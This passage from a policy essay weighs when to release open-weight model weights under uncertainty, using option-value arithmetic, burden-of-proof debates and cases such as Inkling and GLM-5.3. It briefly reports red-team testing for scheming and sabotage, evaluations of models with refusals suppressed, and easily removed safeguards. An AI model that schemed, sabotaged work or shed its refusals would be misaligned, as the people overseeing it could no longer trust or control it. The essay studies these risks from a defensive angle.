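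If both developers had to decide today and could never reconsider, they would have equally good reasons to publish, because the expected harm is the same. But the second developer can wait, run the experiment and publish only if the model passes, while the first would learn nothing from waiting. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, the second developer can't publish first and reverse the decision after a bad result.

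Low confidence is therefore a reason to delay a release if the developer can learn something useful during the delay. There is usually more to learn when confidence is low, but no experiment this year can show how criminals will behave in two years.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out this argument about land development in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area before knowing how much people would later value it undeveloped. They showed that comparing expected benefits with expected costs favours development too much if the comparison ignores what people will learn. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible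 option too often.

*Option value* is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average results should take it into account.

Suppose releasing a model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes 300 units of harm. The developer can release it now, or wait one period, learn the truth and release it only if it is safe.

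release now = 10 + 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 5

wait = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as releasing now, even though it gives up half the benefits of a safe model. A developer who asks only whether the benefits exceed the risks would publish now, because releasing now is better than never releasing.

The two developers at the start of this section would get different answers. For the developer with an untested model, waiting is worth 9.5. The developer who can't learn anything would face the same 5 per cent risk in the second period with only 10 units of benefit left, so publishing then would bring an expected loss of 5. Not publishing at all would be better than publishing then, so waiting is worth 0 and publishing now is the better choice.

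With a benefit of *B* in each period, a probability *p* of danger and a possible harm *H*, waiting wins when

*H* > *B*(1 + *p*) ÷ *p*

In this example, waiting is better than releasing now if the possible harm exceeds the limit of 210 units, but never releasing is better than releasing now only if the possible harm exceeds 400. If it is between 210 and 400, someone who compares only releasing now with never releasing will release the weights when they should have waited.

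### When a rival may publish first

A rival may release an equally harmful model while the developer waits. If the probability of this is *r* and the rival's release has an expected harm of 15 units, the value of waiting falls to 9.5 − 15*r*. Releasing now is better once *r* passes 30 per cent. This is a version of the familiar argument for publishing that somebody else will do it anyway.

The 30 per cent figure depends on counting the harm from the rival's release but none of the benefits. If the rival's model is a perfect substitute, its release has the same expected value as the first developer's, which is 5. If the rival doesn't publish, waiting is worth 9.5. The expected value of waiting is a weighted average of 5 and 9.5, so it can't be below 5, and publishing first never helps, however likely the rival is to publish.

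Most real cases are probably in between. The rival might publish late in the period, or offer a model that is equally dangerous but less useful. A developer may also want to publish first to win customers, but that is not evidence that an early release is better for everyone else.

The example also assumes that waiting reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. If a test never raises a false alarm but misses a share *m* of dangerous models, waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5*m*. Waiting is then better than releasing now only if the test catches more than about 69 per cent of dangerous models. The table shows how different assumptions affect the value of waiting. Releasing now is worth 5 in every row.

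| Assumption | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns the truth | 9.5 | Wait |
| The developer learns nothing | 0 | Release now |
| The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models | 6.6 | Wait |
| The test catches half of them | 2.25 | Release now |
| A rival has a 50 per cent chance of publishing an equally harmful model with no benefits | 2 | Release now |
| A rival has a 50 per cent chance of publishing a perfect substitute | 7.25 | Wait |

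The calculation also assumes that harm is all or nothing, that two dangerous models do no more harm than one, and that benefits to some people can make up for harm to others. It assumes the model is useful for only two periods, so waiting for one of them loses a large share of the benefits. If the model stayed useful for ten, the same delay would lose a much smaller share. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to treat 30 per cent as a rule for real releases. The calculation is more useful for showing which facts matter, especially how much the developer can learn before publishing and what a rival's release would change.

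### Who has to prove what

Uncertainty is called *deep* when people can't agree on even rough probabilities. NTIA described open models in these terms in 2024, when it could not say whether their marginal risks were greater than their marginal benefits. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers need a default, and they disagree about what it should be.

One answer is precaution. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A stronger version requires whoever proposes an activity to show first that it is safe. A formal rule with a similar effect is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome of publishing is a net loss of 280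 units, and the worst outcome of waiting is zero. Maximin therefore favours waiting even if the chance of danger is one in a million.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Inaction has risks too, so a principle that forbids taking risks also forbids doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug because of possible side effects leaves patients with the disease. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

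Withholding weights can be dangerous in the same way. When Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, and Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2 instead. If Z.ai had kept those weights private, Hugging Face would have had fewer tools for responding to the attack. The worst result of waiting can therefore be worse than zero, the value used in the maximin calculation.

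Withholding weights has other, less dramatic downsides. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Google, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. It also warns that relying on a few closed models leaves society with single points of failure. These downsides can be real even though many of the signatories sell, host or use open models. Some may also be hard to reverse. Publishing the weights later won't revive a company that went out of business because it couldn't afford a closed model.

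In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein used option value to defend paying something to avoid irreversible harm, but warned that precautions can also cause irreversible losses.

The open letter would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns governments against restricting open models too soon. NTIA's *Recommendations* likewise said that restrictions on sharing weights should require significant evidence of risk. This standard would protect useful models from restrictions based on speculative fears. But as NTIA acknowledged, the evidence might arise only after a dangerous model is released, when nobody can recall it.

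Whether "demonstrated" refers to harm or to risk matters a great deal here. A controlled trial can demonstrate a risk before anybody is hurt, so a rule that counts such trials as evidence is much safer than one that requires that someone has already been harmed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in July 2026. Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei argues that testing should determine whether openness adds risk. The result may differ between fields. Amodei worries that in biology, an attacker with a capable model could make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this debate too, but mandatory testing would apply to its own products.

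| Position | Who has to produce evidence | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | The developer | The developer withholds the weights. |
| Sunstein's criticism | Anyone proposing either course | Decision-makers compare the risks of both. |
| Demonstrated marginal risk | Whoever wants a restriction | The developer may publish. |
| Mandatory testing | The developer | The test alone doesn't settle it. |

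The burden of proof matters most when confidence is low, as the trial of the hypothetical voice model Lark shows. Callers with Lark succeeded 6 percentage points more often, with an interval from −7 to +19. Under strong precaution, the developer should hold the model back because it has not ruled out nearly tripling the scammers' success rate. Under the letter's approach, the developer can publish because nobody has demonstrated an increase. Mandatory testing would require the trial but would still need a rule for reading an ambiguous result. If a much larger trial narrowed the interval to between 5 and 7 points, the two sides could discuss whether that increase was acceptable instead of arguing about who had to prove it.

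### From confidence to a decision

A developer can account for uncertainty when deciding whether to release weights by keeping a *safety margin* between the model's measured capability and the level judged unacceptable. The less certain the measurement, the larger the margin should be.

Suppose experts decide that a model is unacceptable if it can complete 50 per cent of the attacks in a test. Two models each complete 40 per cent. The standard error is 4 points for the first and 10 for the second, because testers had less time to bring out the second model's full ability. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a developer who wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors, which is 6.6 points for the first model and 16.4 for the second. The highest acceptable score is therefore 43.4 per cent for the first model, which passes, and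 33.6 per cent for the second, which fails.

The margin also has to allow for tests that measured the wrong thing and for later improvements to the model. Z.ai's post-training raised GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by 30 points. A margin wide enough to cover a developer that skilled would have ruled out almost any model with a substantial score on that test. A smaller margin might be reasonable if the threat is a lone criminal, but the assessor should state that assumption.

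Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. They reason that the same ability is more dangerous in an open model because more people can modify the model and nobody can block those who misuse it. The lower threshold adjusts for greater expected harm, so it would make sense even if everyone knew exactly how capable the model was. A safety margin adjusts for uncertainty about how capable it is. Developers should record the two adjustments separately, or they may count the same concern twice or fail to reduce the margin after better testing.

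Developers can also give people limited access while they learn more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, rejects the idea that models must be either open or closed. Thinking Machines lists monitored access through an API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers and early access for vetted defenders. If such access brought 6 units of benefit during the first period of the worked example and did no harm, waiting would be worth 15.5 instead of 9.5. With that access, the developer should wait unless a rival had more than a 70 per cent chance of publishing an equally harmful model with no benefits.

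Limited access has weaknesses. Thinking Machines points out that every expansion helps defenders prepare but also lets more people misuse the model. People who know a company is watching may behave better than those who later download the weights. Approved users who receive the weights could leak them, so a controlled download is not fully reversible either.

Developers are also looking for ways to withhold a dangerous ability while still releasing the model. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data, although a user can supply some of it again later. Researchers have tried putting selected abilities into separate modules that a developer could leave out of the published version, but Tse and colleagues say they have shown this only at small scale.

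Developers have good reason to set a review date whenever they withhold weights. The review can lead to release, and without it the weights could stay withheld simply because nobody looked at the question again. Reviewers should check whether new tests have raised confidence, whether defences have improved, and whether others have published something similar. If the developer publishes the weights instead, a review six months later can warn defenders and inform the next release, but it can't change the original one.

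### How small steps add up

A developer that handles uncertainty well can still contribute to the "boiling frog" problem if it compares its model only with the latest open one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes OpenAI on this point for relying partly on comparisons with existing models when it decided to publish gpt-oss. The article calls such a baseline "a moving target" and reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

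Uncertain measurements make the problem worse. Suppose each new model raises attackers' success rate by 2 percentage points, but the usual test can't detect a difference smaller than 5 points. Every developer can truthfully report no detectable increase over the previous model, yet after ten releases the success rate has risen by 20 points. A larger test would help, but only if someone also compared the tenth model with the first.

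An open release can make the next model easier to build as well as make it look less dangerous by comparison. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. The company also compared Inkling's general abilities with those of other models, including Kimi K2.5.

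Assessors can address this by keeping a second, fixed baseline, such as the level of harm in January 2026, and setting a limit on the total increase from it. If the limit were 20 per cent and each release raised harm by 5 per cent, the fourth release would exceed it. The fixed baseline should measure harm as well as capability, since better defences might make a capable model less dangerous than a weaker one was two years earlier.

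A fixed limit is difficult for one company to enforce. The developer of the fourth model could reasonably argue that withholding it would achieve little if a competitor published an equivalent the following week. Comparing the model with existing ones is still the right way to estimate what its release adds. The fixed baseline serves a separate purpose, which is to judge whether the total risk has become intolerable. If it has, governments or developers acting together would have to respond.

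### NTIA chooses to monitor

NTIA considered three approaches in July 2024. The government could restrict open weights, keep evaluating them while building the ability to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose the second because the evidence didn't show that restrictions were appropriate at the time, or that they would never be appropriate.

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. Officials would choose warning signs for each risk and decide beforehand how they might respond. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and in open ones. The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

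Uncertainty shaped this policy. NTIA would have had less reason to recommend monitoring if it had been confident that the risks were low, and it could have recommended restrictions if it had been confident that they were high. But a developer deciding whether to publish that month could do so as freely as if NTIA had found little risk.

The policy didn't last in its original form. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the report. That order had also required some developers to give the government their safety test results, which NTIA counted among its sources of evidence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, which was closer to the third approach. But some monitoring continued. CAISI, the successor to the government institute that NTIA expected to test leading models, later assessed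 GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The gap between closed and open models seems to have narrowed. NTIA quotes commenters who put it at about six months to a year and a half. By July 2026, AISI's estimate for cyber abilities was 4 to 7 months. These figures measure different things, but a shorter gap would leave officials less time to use the option that NTIA tried to preserve.

By August 2026 the government appeared to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios, and it had already intervened with closed ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. No government could have brought about a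 worldwide shutdown of a model that was already on thousands of private computers.

### Thinking Machines publishes Inkling

Thinking Machines' rule for releases, published on 31 July 2026, is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and let each release inform the next. The company had already published Inkling's weights on 15 July.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling in three ways. Its staff assessed the model's dangerous knowledge and skills, its willingness to help with many kinds of misuse, and its responses to harmful text, images and sound in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to bring out abilities related to weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned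 the model to see how dangerous it could become. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that some tests used versions with their refusals suppressed.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, which is plausible for many skills. Inkling scored 63.8 per cent on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work with computer tools, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 per cent. The company recognised that matching existing models was not enough, and considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make dangerous abilities easier to use.

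The Inkling model card should probably have stated different levels of confidence for different areas. Its three tests of audio skill include no results from other open-weight models, so the comparison with those models had less support for audio than for text. The missing results don't show that Inkling was dangerous, because the tests measure ordinary ability. The card's safety conclusion covers all areas at once and gives no range, confidence level or review date.

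Uncertainty affected the timing of a second release. When Inkling came out, Thinking Machines held back the weights of the lighter Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios. It had published them by the end of the month. For Inkling itself, there is little sign that stated uncertainty changed the outcome. Under the company's rule, it could do so if the company explained what it means for evidence to "support" an option. A best estimate below the limit might be enough, or the whole plausible range might have to be below it. Because Lark's interval is wide, these two interpretations could lead to opposite decisions about it.

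### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is a clearer case of doubt affecting a release. The model's cyber abilities surprised the company, which took two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so this praise isn't fully independent.

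The delay doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. If each period in the worked example lasts a year, waiting two weeks loses about 0.4 units of benefit. A two-week review would make up for that loss if it caught about 3 per cent of dangerous models and the developer then withheld them.

But the review could prevent harm in this way only if Z.ai was willing to change its plan. The company announced the length of the delay at the outset, and the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, exactly two weeks later, according to the German site KIberblick's article *GLM-5.3*. The delay changed the release date and gave selected partners a short head start, but it didn't visibly change the final decision. The timing doesn't prove, however, that Z.ai would have published the weights whatever the tests showed.

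Z.ai said it had introduced systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but these don't come with the published weights. Later tests also found that the model's refusals were easy to remove.

The usual comparison with open models would have given Z.ai a reason for more caution here. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card reports a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench for the new model and 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3. That is a large increase, unlike the small ones that a moving baseline can hide. The company's surprise was also evidence that its forecasts of this ability were unreliable, which would have justified a wider safety margin. However, Z.ai could argue that defenders needed the model urgently and that withholding it would leave them dependent on a few American companies.

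### Three zones for deciding on release

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 came too late to govern the release of GLM-5.3. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | What the remaining risk looks like | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified versions without safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor the effects |
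| Yellow | Tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take further measures | Use staged or restricted access, or host the model while considering a full release |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

The yellow zone causes the most difficulty. A model that is tolerable only because its developer checks customers' identities and filters their requests shouldn't have a full open release, since the developer can do neither once people run the model themselves. If someone discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures elsewhere, such as action by hosting sites.

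The framework states that risk estimates for open weights "carry wider uncertainty", but it doesn't explain how a wide range affects a model's zone. An assessor's best estimate might be in the green zone, with a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is in the red zone. Someone who uses the best estimate would publish the weights, while someone who uses the upper end of the range would suspend the release. The framework also has no numbers for how much lower the thresholds for open models should be.

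A developer could fill this gap by deciding, before testing, what chance of being in the red zone it will accept. If the limit were 1 per cent, the model with a 10 per cent chance would stay under restricted access until further tests narrowed the range. The acceptable chance should depend on how bad the red-zone outcome is and on the benefits people would lose during the delay.

The amount of testing depends on another comparison that can change. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. As closed models improve, a new open model as capable as GLM-5.3 could eventually qualify for lighter checks without being any safer. The framework's red lines don't depend on this comparison, and Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review periodically whether cumulative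 progress has changed the right threshold for release. Neither precaution will work well if lighter testing fails to reveal that a model has reached the threshold, so a developer should base the amount of testing on the harm a model might do as well as on how it compares with the best closed models.
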